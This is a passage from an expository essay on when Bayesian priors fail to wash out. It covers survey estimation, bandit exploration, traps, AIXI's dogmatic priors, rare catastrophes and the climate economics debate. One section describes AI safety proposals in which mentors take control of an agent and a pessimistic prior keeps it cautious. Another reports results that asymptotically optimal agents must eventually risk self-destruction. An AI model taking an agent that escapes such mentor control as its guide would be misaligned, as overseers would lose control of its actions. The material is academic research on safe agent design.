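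Sims also pointed out that the agent could learn about untested people if it assumed that θ varies smoothly with their traits. Robins and Wasserman reply that this fails with very many traits, because θ would have to be extremely smooth. The contraction rate formula supports them. With 100,000 traits and β = 1, the agent would need 2^100,002 times as much data to halve its error.

They accept that a prior that depends on p can work, but call the approach "frequentist pursuit" because it aims to reproduce an answer that non-Bayesian statisticians already have. "There is nothing wrong with it, but why bother?" they ask. They also cite an argument by Robins and Ritov that a sincere Bayesian's prior for θ shouldn't depend on p. If the agent has already asked the survey's designer for an opinion about θ, it should learn nothing more about θ from the values of p. Ritov and colleagues describe a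 statistician who wants to know which students are firstborn. The university chose its sampling probabilities using everything it knew about the students, but seeing those probabilities would give the statistician no reason to change an opinion about who is firstborn.

*On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022) offers another defence of the Bayesian, which keeps the ordinary posterior for the cells and combines it with the known values of p to predict what further samples would contain. This gives almost exactly the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. The paper argues that no Bayesian principle forbids this, because an agent always needs outside information to connect its model to a real population. This may be a sensible way to report a survey, but an agent that had to bet on ψ would still have a posterior concentrated near one half, and to maximise expected utility it would have to use that posterior,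 not the reported estimate.

### A prior made for one question

Ritov and colleagues distinguish Bayesians who treat the prior as a statement of belief from those who treat it as a tool and choose one that gives good results. For the second kind, they construct a prior in which the expected value of θ in each cell depends on 1/p, and show that the resulting estimate of ψ is about as good as the weighted one. But an agent with this prior can fail to learn other quantities, such as the average of θ among cells with a high chance of testing. If the agent later becomes interested in one of these, it will have the wrong prior.

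They illustrate a similar problem with two unrelated pictures that come with Matlab, a simulated jet of fluid and a human spine. They added random noise to the first and restored it with a Bayesian method that pulls every pixel towards the average brightness. This cut the mean squared error by about 65 percent. They then estimated a weighted sum of the original pixels, using the brightness of the spine picture as the weights. The typical error was 1.04 when they used the noisy picture and 19.01 when they used the restored one.

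The restored picture is better pixel by pixel, but it makes bright areas slightly too dark and dark areas slightly too bright. The prior implies that these small errors will nearly cancel in a sum with unrelated weights. Here they add up because the two pictures, though not chosen to make the method fail, both have large light and dark areas that happen to be correlated.

Ritov and colleagues also prove a theorem similar to Doob's. If some estimator has an error of order 1/√n whatever the truth is, then a Bayesian agent is certain that its own posterior will converge at least that fast. In the antibody survey, for example, the agent with independent uniform priors expects to be accurate about ψ because it is already almost certain that ψ is within 0.001 of one half. As with Doob's theorem, this certainty doesn't help if the prior is wrong.

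### Independence as a strong opinion

Linero (2023), in *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior*, shows that independent priors on θ and p usually amount to a very strong opinion, even though the argument that θ shouldn't depend on p makes them look cautious. *Ignorability* is a standard assumption about missing data with two parts. The first is that among people with the same traits, those with recorded outcomes are like those without. The second is that the agent's priors about outcomes and about what gets recorded are independent. Together they let the agent ignore how the data came to be missing.

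In the antibody survey, the first part is true by design, and the second causes the problem. The raw share of positive tests is 0.82 and the truth is 0.70, so the *selection bias*, the error from testing some cells more than others, is 0.12. With independent uniform priors, the agent's prior for this bias has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of less than 0.0002, so the true bias is almost 700 standard deviations from what the agent expects. Li's prior leaves the average of the cells open, but under it the bias still has a standard deviation of at most 0.0003.

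Linero finds the same thing in a common model for estimating the effect of a treatment while adjusting for P traits of the patients. Suppose the agent has independent priors for how the traits influence the outcome and how they influence the treatment. Its prior for the total bias is then approximately normal, with mean zero and variance c/P for some constant c, because two independent directions in a high-dimensional space are almost certain to be nearly perpendicular. An agent that measures 100 times as many traits therefore initially expects a bias only a tenth as large. But measuring more traits is no reason to think that doctors chose their patients more randomly.

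Data don't necessarily correct this opinion. Linero shows that if the number of traits grows in proportion to the number of patients, the estimated effect can keep an error proportional to the original bias, however many patients there are. He calls such a prior "dogmatic", a term he takes from Sims.

Linero's main remedy is to estimate each patient's expected treatment from their traits and add the estimate to the outcome model as another variable. This variable has its own coefficient, so the prior no longer rules out a large selection bias. Sims did something similar with his groups, but Linero justifies the remedy by what the agent believes rather than by how well a non-Bayesian method performs. This answers the charge of frequentist pursuit well, because few people who worry about selection bias would endorse a prior that almost excludes it.

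Independent priors do less harm when the traits are closely related or when only a few of them matter. Robins and Wasserman note that an agent can have independent priors and still be sure that θ and p rise together, for example if it thinks both increase with age. But Linero finds little benefit in leaving out the correction even in the favourable cases.

### Intervals in infinite dimensions

An agent that learns slowly may also misjudge how uncertain it should be. In smooth problems with few unknowns, a 95 percent Bayesian interval contains the truth in about 95 percent of large samples. Freedman (1999), in *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters*, shows that this can fail when there are infinitely many unknowns, even if the agent's estimates converge on the truth.

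His agent wants to learn an endless list of numbers b₁, b₂, b₃, … whose squares have a finite sum. They could be the sizes of the waves that add up to an unknown curve. The agent measures each number with a normal error of variance 1/n, where n is the sample size. In the main example, its prior for bᵢ is normal with mean zero and variance 1/i², so it expects later numbers to be closer to zero. The total squared error of its estimates shrinks to zero as n grows, for every such list. The agent then draws a ball around its estimate that contains 95 percent of the posterior probability.

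The prior pulls each estimate towards zero, and far along the list this pull is stronger than the data. For any particular list, the resulting errors are a fixed bias that repeated samples don't remove, although from the agent's point of view they are random and tend to average out. By Freedman's formulas, this bias accounts for an eighth of the variance that the agent assigns to its total squared error. The ball contains the truth in about 92 percent of samples if the bias is one standard deviation larger than the agent expects, and in about 73 percent if it is three standard deviations larger.

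Freedman proves that, for almost every list drawn from the agent's own prior, this deviation becomes arbitrarily large in both directions as n grows. The ball almost always misses the truth at some sample sizes and almost always contains it at others. But the deviation grows no faster than the square root of log n, so an agent whose prior is right would wait an extremely long time for the worst cases.

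The error is more serious if the truth isn't typical of the prior. Suppose bᵢ² is 1/i^1.5, so the numbers shrink more slowly than the agent expects. When n is 10,000, the agent expects a total squared error of about 0.016, but the actual error is about 0.17, and the ball almost never contains the truth. Lists like this exist arbitrarily close to every other list. Freedman also shows that, for any given rate of convergence, the expected error repeatedly exceeds that rate for topologically typical lists.

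Freedman finds that if the prior variances fall exponentially, the usual coverage returns for this measure of error and for most lists drawn from the prior. But an agent with that prior is even more confident that the later numbers are tiny. With variances of e^(−i) and the same slowly shrinking list, the agent would expect a total squared error of about 0.001 at n = 10,000, but the actual error would be about 0.63.

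## Finite horizons and evidence the agent never collects

Most of the agents discussed so far receive the same data whatever they do. Often, though, an agent gets evidence about an option only by choosing it, so the agent's prior affects which evidence it collects.

Suppose an agent chooses each round between a safe option that pays 0.5 and an untried one that pays either 1 every time or 0 every time. One trial would reveal which. Let p be the agent's prior probability that the untried option is good, and suppose that T rounds remain. If the agent tries it now, it gets 1 in every round with probability p. Otherwise it gets nothing this round and 0.5 in each of the other T − 1. Trying therefore beats always taking the safe option when

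p × T + (1 − p) × 0.5 × (T − 1) > 0.5 × T

which simplifies to p > 1/(T + 1). With nine rounds left, the option needs a prior probability above 10 percent. The threshold rises as the rounds run out, so an agent that declines to try the option now will never try it.

An endless future doesn't remove the threshold if the agent discounts. Let each round count γ times as much as the one before, so that a payment of x in every round is worth x/(1 − γ). Trying is then worthwhile when

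p/(1 − γ) + (1 − p) × 0.5 × γ/(1 − γ) > 0.5/(1 − γ)

or p > (1 − γ)/(2 − γ). For γ = 0.9, this is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091.

An agent that starts with p = 0.05 never tries the option, while one that starts with p = 0.10 tries it immediately. If the option is good, the second agent earns twice as much as the first in every round, and the first never sees evidence of this. This happens even though there are only two hypotheses, both agents give each one positive probability, and a single observation would show which is true. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) notes that Bayesian agents can fail in this way even with finitely many deterministic hypotheses. An updateless agent with the same prior would make the same choice, since payoffs in one branch don't depend on what the agent does in another.

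Slow learning makes the problem worse, because the agent has to pay for many trials. The agent that gave odds of a million to one on a fair coin needed about 690 tosses to change its mind, but it saw those tosses for free. Suppose it now sees a toss only if it buys the 55-cent ticket. On average, each ticket loses 5 cents if the coin is fair and gains 5 cents if the chance of heads is 0.6. At those odds, the first ticket can't be worth buying unless more than a million tosses remain. An agent with 100,000 tosses left never buys one, so it never changes its mind, even if the chance of heads is 0.6.

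### Good experiments that end too soon

An agent can also try a good option, have bad luck and give up on it. Suppose the untried option now yields a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it is bad, and otherwise yields nothing. The agent starts at even odds that the option is good, with γ = 0.9. Each success multiplies those odds by 4, and each failure divides them by 4. The best policy is to give up as soon as failures outnumber successes by two, because at odds of 1 to 16 the expected loss from another trial exceeds its expected benefit.

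A good option reaches a two-failure lead with probability (0.2/0.8)², or 1/16. The agent then returns to the safe option, learns nothing more, and earns 0.5 per round instead of an average of 0.8. If γ is 0.99, the agent keeps trying the option until failures lead by three, which lowers the chance of this mistake to 1/64. The chance is above zero for every γ below 1.

The economist Michael Rothschild studied this problem in 1974 for a shop that doesn't know how its customers will respond to different prices. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* explains that such a shop is often in the position of a gambler choosing between two slot machines with unknown payouts, a problem known as a *two-armed bandit*. Rothschild showed that a shop that experiments optimally can still settle permanently on the worse price. Two identical shops with the same prior may therefore end up charging different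 prices if their early customers differ.

The general rule for such problems is to choose the option with the highest *Gittins index* in every round. An option's index is the fixed payment per round that would leave the agent indifferent between taking the payment forever and trying the option, with the freedom to switch to the payment later. This rule maximises expected discounted reward if options don't change while the agent ignores them and trying one gives the agent no information about the others.

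For the untried option that always pays 1 or always pays 0, the index is

p / (1 − γ × (1 − p))

At p = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the index is 0.34, although the expected payment from a single trial is only 0.05. The difference is the value of what the agent might learn. The agent would try the uncertain option if the safe one paid 0.3, but not if it paid 0.5. The index balances payoff against information exactly, but it uses the agent's prior to calculate both, so it doesn't correct for a wrong prior.

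### When beliefs stop short of the truth

*Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) studies an agent that can give up some reward now for information that might bring more later. Under general conditions, the agent's beliefs converge, but not necessarily to the truth. Whether learning everything is optimal depends on the problem.

An agent can stop learning when all the hypotheses it still considers predict the same results from the act that looks best. Suppose a baker knows that 500 customers a day will buy a loaf at $5. Each extra dollar on the price loses either 150 customers or 50, and the baker thinks these equally likely. The expected loss is 100 customers per dollar, so $5 maximizes expected revenue, at $2,500 a day. But both hypotheses predict 500 sales at that price, so a baker who cares only about today's revenue will charge $5 forever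 and never learn which is true. If a dollar loses only 50 customers, the best price is $7.50, and the baker is missing about $312 a day.

A baker who cares about the future might experiment. If sales never varied by chance, charging $5.10 for one day would reveal the answer and cost about $1 in expected revenue. If sales typically vary by 50 loaves a day, the 10-loaf difference at $5.10 is hard to detect. Charging $6 would produce a 100-loaf difference but cost $100 a day in expected revenue. Aghion, Bolton and colleagues (1991), in *Optimal Learning by Experimentation*, likewise treat problems with and without noise separately. They find that local features of the payoff function, such as its smoothness, are crucial to whether the agent eventually gets the highest possible payoff.

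Other people can make experiments less informative too. In *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, a buyer may refuse an offer in order to influence the seller's later prices. The seller then often does best by posting prices that reveal nothing useful.

### Acts that cannot be undone

A patient agent is more willing to experiment because a failed trial takes up only a small part of a long future. Patience doesn't have this effect if there are *traps*, situations that the agent can never leave. Suppose the untried option, if bad, yields 0 forever and the agent can't return to the safe one. Trying it is then worthwhile when p × T > 0.5 × T, or p > 0.5, however many rounds remain. An agent with p = 0.45 will never try the option, while one with p = 0.55 will try it at once and, if the option is bad, find out when it can no longer switch back.

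*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows the difficulty in its simplest form with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing tells the agent which is which. No learning method can guarantee a good result without further assumptions. A Bayesian agent has a way to choose only because its prior favours one action.

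### A prior that enforces any policy

An agent that suspects a trap may act differently even where no trap exists. The best-known results concern AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives simpler ones more prior probability, and maximises its expected discounted reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal on average under this prior but not in every environment, and that it stops exploring once it is certain enough.

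"Simpler" depends on the programming language. This matters little for prediction, because changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors when the sequence is computable and deterministic. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that there is no such guarantee for AIXI's actions. For any computable policy π, they construct a *dogmatic prior* that makes AIXI follow π as long as the expected reward from doing so, on a scale from 0 to 1, stays above some small ε.

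The construction starts with an ordinary prior over all these environments and adds one more, "hell". Hell behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows π, but pays nothing forever after the first departure. The new prior gives hell a weight of 1/2 and multiplies all the original weights by ε/2. As long as the agent follows π, both parts of the prior give the same probability to everything it sees, so their relative weights stay at 1 to ε. Departing from π can therefore be worth at most

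ε/(1 + ε)

which is less than ε. Following π is worth more than that, so the agent follows it and never tests the threat.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and π gets every third digit right. With ε = 0.1, the agent gives hell a probability of 91 percent, so it values departing from π at no more than 0.091. It therefore keeps following π and gets a third of the digits right, although random guessing would get half right on average.

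This prior rules nothing out and isn't especially extreme. With ε = 0.1, every original hypothesis keeps at least a twentieth of its weight. An agent that was only watching a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads would typically need about 150 tosses to overcome a factor of 20 in favour of a fair coin. AIXI never overcomes this prior. Its forecasts about the results of its own policy become accurate, but it doesn't learn what would happen if it acted differently.

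Leike and Hutter add that a dogmatic prior can keep an agent on any slot machine that pays something on average. If the agent has a fixed, finite lifetime, then for any policy there is such a prior that makes it the only optimal one. But in a sequence prediction task, an agent that cares only about the next reward does succeed, because expected losses in later rounds don't affect its choices. Bayesian agents also learn to act optimally in *ergodic* Markov decision processes, where they can always get back to any state, if their effective horizon grows without limit. These environments have no traps, and the agent becomes ever more willing to give up immediate reward for information.

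Leike and Hutter consider the programming languages behind dogmatic priors unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They describe Markus Müller's attempt to weight languages by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the weights never settle. Ten years after their paper, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes bad priors as a problem for AIXI. Even if nobody would choose a dogmatic prior, the problem with the safe option would remain, because a prior of 0.05 is an ordinary opinion there.

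### Which agents eventually act optimally

A natural test for a learning agent is whether it eventually does as well as an agent that knows the true environment. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of this test. An agent is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if the gap between the value of its policy and that of the best policy shrinks to zero in every environment it considers. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the gap shrinks to zero on average over time, so it can keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare.

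Hutter had conjectured that AIXI passes the weaker test. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it doesn't, and that no agent that simply maximises expected reward under a fixed prior can pass it for all computable environments. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give an example in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. A safe option gives a reward of 1/2. A risky one gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns probability 1/2 to that time never coming. With γ = 0.9, trying the risky option in the first round is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it in round 100 and gets 0, it becomes 99 percent sure that the option will never give a reward, and it never tries again, so it won't find out if the rewards start in round 1,000.

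Lattimore and Hutter show that exploring more can't fully solve the problem for deterministic agents, which never choose at random. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop choosing "down" for long stretches. It will then never discover if it is in a different environment, where every "down" after a long enough stretch of them gives a reward of 1. Randomising avoids this problem, because an agent that explores with probability 1/t in round t explores less and less but never stops. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, constructed such an agent, called Inq. It explores more often when it expects to learn more, and it is strongly optimal as long as it doesn't become ever more farsighted.

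### Exploring against the prior's advice

Inq is one of several agents designed to collect evidence that a Bayesian maximiser would not. With *forced exploration*, the agent sometimes tries an option even though the expected reward doesn't justify it. An *optimistic* agent acts on the hypothesis that predicts the most reward among those still consistent with the data. *Posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling, draws one hypothesis at random according to the agent's current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true.

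The table compares the three on the original choice with p = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, giving total discounted reward relative to always taking the safe option, which is worth 5. The agent with forced exploration tries the other option with probability 1/100 in each round until it has tried it once.

| Rule | Option is good | Option is bad, agent can return | Option is a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
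| Forced exploration | +0.46 | −0.05 | −0.46 |
| Optimism | +5.0 | −0.5 | −5.0 |
| Posterior sampling | +1.7 | −0.17 | −1.7 |

If the agent can return, exploring risks a small loss for a possible gain ten times as large. Each rule still loses slightly on average by the agent's own prior, in exchange for depending less on that prior. If the option may be a trap, the possible loss is as large as the possible gain. All three rules are also certain to try the option eventually, so if it is a trap, an agent following any of them will end up in it.

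The same pattern appears in the general theorems. Optimistic agents become optimal whenever the class of environments is finite, according to *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends posterior sampling as a remedy for bad priors, since an agent that sometimes acts as if hell didn't exist will discover its error if hell doesn't exist. Posterior sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. But the guarantee in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) that the agent's total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of rounds holds only if the agent can recover from its mistakes.

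Cohen and colleagues (2020) prove that strongly optimal agents cannot avoid this danger, assuming that the true environment never offers near-maximal reward forever. For any event, such as the agent's own destruction, the agent will with probability one either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. If the agent tried some course of action only finitely often, it would be ignoring an environment in which one more try brings maximal reward forever. So it has to keep trying every course of action, including any that might destroy it. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never rule it out.

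Asymptotic optimality compares an agent with the best policy available from its current position. In a trap every policy is equally bad, so an agent can meet this standard by falling into one. Asymptotic optimality is therefore a poor reason to prefer an agent to a cautious Bayesian.

An agent that explores can also collect the wrong evidence. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine whose alarm rings either once, at a time the agent doesn't know, or never. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between two modes. One reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns the display off, while the other shows an endless stream of random digits and colours. An agent rewarded for observations that are hard to predict chooses the random display, whatever its discount factor. It can't make up for this by waiting,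 because any finite silence is consistent with both a later alarm and no alarm. Rewarding the total information gained about the environment, without discounting, avoids such mistakes when there are finitely many hypotheses and each has positive prior probability.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

In several recent proposals, the agent gets evidence about dangerous options from someone who already knows which ones are safe. In Plaut and colleagues' proposal, the agent asks a mentor for help when its situation is unlike any it has seen before. If what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, its average shortfall per round compared with the mentor goes to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks for help, even though some mistakes are irreversible.

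Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, give a Bayesian agent a deliberately pessimistic prior. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. Once the agent is used to good rewards, it expects that trying something new could gain it little and lose it a lot. A dogmatic prior has much the same effect, but here the designers want the agent to stick to what it knows. The agent gets new evidence from mentors, who take control at random times and whenever its expected value falls too low. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent comes to do about as well as its best mentor in all but a vanishing share of rounds, and that its own reward-seeking policy won't cause certain simple kinds of unprecedented event before a mentor does.

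The mentors have to control many rounds. In the schedule that Ebtekar and Cohen analyse, a random takeover starts with probability t^(−1/3) in round t and lasts for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) rounds. For γ = 0.9, mentors would still be in control about a fifth of the time after a million rounds, and about 3 percent of the time after a billion. The guarantee also covers only what the mentors do. If they always take the safe option, the agent will match them at 0.5 per round, and its beliefs about the untried option will not change from the prior.

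## One-shot choices, rare events and processes seen only once

Unlike an agent that could have tried an option but never did, some agents have no chance to collect more evidence. They may face a choice only once, worry about an event that has never happened, or see only one of the many histories that were possible.

### Choices made once

A 75-year-old patient has to decide whether to have an operation. The hospital has records of 10,000 earlier patients, and 2 percent of them died, but all of them were under 60. Let s be the patient's probability that age makes no difference to the risk. If it does make a difference, the patient expects the risk to be 20 percent. The overall estimate is then

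risk = s × 0.02 + (1 − s) × 0.20

With s = 0.95 the risk is 2.9 percent, and with s = 0.5 it is 11 percent. If the operation is worth having only when the risk is below 5 percent, the first patient agrees to it and the second declines. More records of younger patients would not change s, as with any non-identified parameter. The result of the operation would be some evidence about s, but it would come too late for the only choice it could have improved.

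Similarity is usually a matter of degree. If an agent's prior for two quantities is jointly normal, the correlation ρ is part of that prior and expresses how alike the agent thinks the two cases are. Learning the first quantity exactly reduces the agent's standard deviation for the second to √(1 − ρ²) of its original value, which is 44 percent if ρ is 0.9 and 87 percent if ρ is 0.5.

An agent can learn about similarity from other pairs of cases. The hospital may have records of fifty other operations on patients of all ages, and if older patients usually did about as well as younger ones, our patient has a reason to raise s. But the patient must judge whether this operation resembles all fifty or only the six that also involved the heart. Using more records therefore requires another judgment of similarity. Two agents may well agree on that judgment, and their priors then wash out, but the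 records don't guarantee that they will agree.

### Events that have not happened yet

A town wants to know how often its river floods badly. It assumes that floods happen independently at a constant yearly rate λ, and gives λ a *Gamma(a, b)* prior, which has a density proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ) and a mean of a/b. After k floods in T years, the posterior is Gamma(a + k, b + T), with mean

(a + k) / (b + T)

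If there have been no floods, the mean is a/(b + T). If two agents both have b = 1, but one has a = 1 and the other has a = 0.1, their means differ by a factor of ten after a century without floods, and still do after a millennium. A few floods would quickly reduce that factor.

| Floods in 999 years | Mean yearly rate, a = 1 | Mean yearly rate, a = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 | 10 |
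| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.0011 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.0110 | 0.0101 | 1.09 |

The probability of no floods in T years is e^(−λT), which is close to 1 for every rate λ well below 1/T. Years without floods rule out high rates but hardly discriminate among low ones, so the relative probabilities of very low rates still depend on the prior. The agent with a = 0.1 began with a probability of 53 percent that the rate was below one flood in a thousand years, and the other began with 0.1 percent. Unlike the prior for the weight of Savage's potato, λ^(a−1) keeps the same shape near zero however closely one looks, so a longer period without floods never makes it nearly flat over the rates that remain plausible.

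In absolute terms, the agents converge. After 999 quiet years, their probabilities of a flood next year differ by only 0.0009. Whether that difference matters depends on what a flood would cost. If it would do $100 million of damage, the expected yearly loss is about $100,000 for one agent and $10,000 for the other, and only the first will pay $30,000 a year for a barrier that prevents it. After 9,999 quiet years, the expected losses are $10,000 and $1,000, so neither will pay. But if a flood would do $1 billion of damage, they still disagree about the barrier after 9,999 years. The larger the possible damage, the more quiet years it takes for them to agree, and no number of years is enough for every possible loss.

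If the true rate is above zero, a flood eventually comes and the priors begin to wash out. But the average wait could be 5,000 years, and the first flood does its damage before anyone can learn from it.

Human extinction is an event of this kind. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use the same likelihood, e^(−μt), where μ is a constant yearly rate of extinction from natural causes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the rate were one in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million. They therefore treat one in 14,000 as an almost certain upper bound, and think the rate is probably below one in 87,000.

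They don't estimate how far below. The two Gamma priors would put the rate at about one in 200,000 and one in 2 million a year, and 200,000 years of survival favour the second figure over the first by a factor of only 2.5. With 8 billion people alive, these rates imply 40,000 and 4,000 expected deaths a year. That difference would matter to a government deciding how much to spend on asteroid defence.

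### Losses that grow faster than their probabilities shrink

In the flood example the loss was large but fixed. Economists often use a utility function under which losses have no limit. It has *constant relative risk aversion*, which means that a person's reluctance to risk a given share of their consumption is the same whether they are rich or poor:

U(c) = c^(1−α) / (1 − α)

Here c is consumption and α measures risk aversion. With α = 2, U is −1/c, which falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Geweke (2001), in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility*, showed that small changes in prior information can determine whether expected utility exists under this function. If the logarithm of consumption is normal with a known mean and variance, expected utility is finite. If the agent has to learn the mean and variance from data in the standard Bayesian way, expected utility is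 minus infinity unless α is exactly 1.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, builds on this result. In his model, the growth of consumption over the next two centuries or so has an unknown spread s. The agent has n observations and a prior for s proportional to s^(−k). Given s, growth might be normal, with very thin tails. But the agent has to average over all the values s might have, and this produces a Student-t distribution, in which the probability density of a fall of size y in log consumption shrinks only like

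y^(−(n+k))

The value of an extra unit of consumption after such a fall is e^(αy). An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the expected value of an extra unit is infinite for every finite n.

With α = 2 and n + k = 100, the product of the two terms shrinks until y reaches 50 and then grows. A fall of 50 in log consumption leaves people with about 2 × 10^−22 of what they consume today. Nobody could survive on that, so the infinity doesn't describe a risk that anyone faces.

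Weitzman therefore sets a floor D on consumption, below which people die. He derives it from how much a society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction. Using ordinary estimates of what people pay to avoid individual deaths, he gets a D of about 1 percent of present consumption. He thinks the figure for civilisation as a whole should be much larger, and a figure ten times as large lowers D to about 0.1 percent. His *dismal theorem* states that, for any n and k, the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption grows without limit as D approaches zero.

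Whether two agents' priors still matter depends on the consumption floor. After studying all the evidence, two agents might give a fall to the floor probabilities of one in 100,000 and one in a million, and both otherwise expect consumption to stay the same. With α = 2 and a floor of 1 percent of today's consumption, an extra unit of consumption is worth 10,000 times as much at the floor as it is today. The agents then value a guaranteed extra unit in the future at 1.1 and 1.01 present units, so they nearly agree. With a floor of 0.1 percent, they value it at 11 and 2 present units.

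As with the floods, enough data would settle the matter for any given floor, but no amount of data settles it for every floor. An agent can avoid the infinity by choosing a prior that makes large values of s extremely improbable, but Weitzman replies that the finite result then depends critically on that choice.

Weitzman had already applied the idea to financial markets. American shares have returned about 7 percent a year after inflation over the past century, compared with about 1 percent for the safest bills. With risk aversion of α = 2, a standard formula predicts a gap of only 0.08 percentage points if economists insert past averages. In *A Unified Bayesian Theory of Equity "Puzzles"*, Weitzman (2005) argues that investors also face a background risk inherited from their priors, and that this risk does not shrink uniformly to zero as data accumulate. A single number describing the prior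 can then account for the gap, the low return on bills and the volatility of shares. Fitting three facts with one number is impressive, but Weitzman infers the prior from the prices it is supposed to explain, so the fit is weak evidence that investors think this way.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, answered the dismal theorem in several papers. *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) accepts that the choice of distribution matters but argues that the theorem's conditions are too special to cover many real cases. A longer version, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), separates two ways rare events can affect a decision. Planners deciding how far from a geological fault to allow buildings might first consider only earthquakes likely to happen once a century, then add those likely once a millennium,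 and so on. Under *weak tail dominance*, adding rarer earthquakes changes the best distance, but the distance eventually settles. Under *strong tail dominance*, the distance keeps growing, so there is no best one. The dismal theorem describes the strong kind.

Nordhaus objects to the utility function. If utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth is 10^−1,000,000. No society would do that, so he suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. He also observes that the theorem doesn't include policies. If nobody can stop the worst asteroids, their probability makes no difference to what anyone should do.

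Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replies that Nordhaus uses the same utility function in his own models. If altering the function at extremes that nobody has observed changes the results, then Nordhaus's results aren't robust either. This is a fair reply to the objection about utility, but it doesn't answer the point about policy.

Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagree about which cases are similar enough to count as evidence, as our two patients did. Weitzman took 22 published studies of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and averaged their estimates of the extreme values. After allowing for carbon that warming might release from soils and the sea floor, he estimated about a 5 percent chance of warming by more than 10°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C, figures he calls "unbelievably crude". Nordhaus objects that independent studies of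 one quantity should be pooled, which narrows the range. In his example, averaging the upper limits from a sample of 10 and a sample of 10,000 gives a limit about 18 times too high. Weitzman answers that most climate scientists would regard the studies as different models, any of which might be right, rather than repeated measurements from one model. In that case averaging them keeps the tails, but the 22 studies don't settle whether they are related in the way he describes.

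Nordhaus then uses 400,000 years of temperature and carbon dioxide records from Antarctic ice to derive an upper limit of about 12°C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide, which would rule out strong tail dominance. However, Weitzman notes that carbon dioxide stayed roughly between 180 and 280 parts per million over the last 800,000 years, and that it had reached 385 by 2009. The limit therefore holds only if the climate responds outside that range much as it did inside it.

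Nordhaus takes wars, revolutions and depressions as the nearest comparison for economic collapse. He looked at ten-year changes in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found falls of more than half in 1.1 percent of cases. If the chance of consumption falling below a fraction c of its old level shrinks like c^k, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite when k is greater than α. Nordhaus's estimates of k range from about 2.3 for the worst collapses to 4.2 for all large ones, so the value is finite at α = 2. At α = 3, which many economists would still accept, the lower estimates of k are too small to make it finite. The most extreme observations all come from Liberia, so the evidence about the most important part of the tail comes largely from one country.

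Weak tail dominance is enough to keep a prior important, and Nordhaus doesn't deny that it occurs, though he seems right that nobody has found a real case of strong tail dominance. Quiggin, in *The importance of 'extremely unlikely' events*, argues that ignoring the upper tail would lead us to seriously underestimate the cost of carbon emissions, because damage rises ever faster with temperature and people value each lost unit of consumption more as they get poorer. Nordhaus concludes in his published reply, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011), that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies.

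### Catastrophes that leave no observers

For some events, a quiet record may be weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be around to study the alternative. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, illustrates this with a simple model. Let P be the probability that a huge volcanic eruption happened in some past period, and let Q be the probability that humans would have survived it. Among the histories that have survivors, the share with an eruption is

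PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this is 1/11. Survivors who estimate the risk from how often eruptions appear in such histories will underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named the effect in *Anthropic Shadow* and applied it to impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars.

Critics reply that an agent who conditions on everything it knows needs no correction. For any value of P,

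P(record and survival) = P(record) × P(survival given the record)

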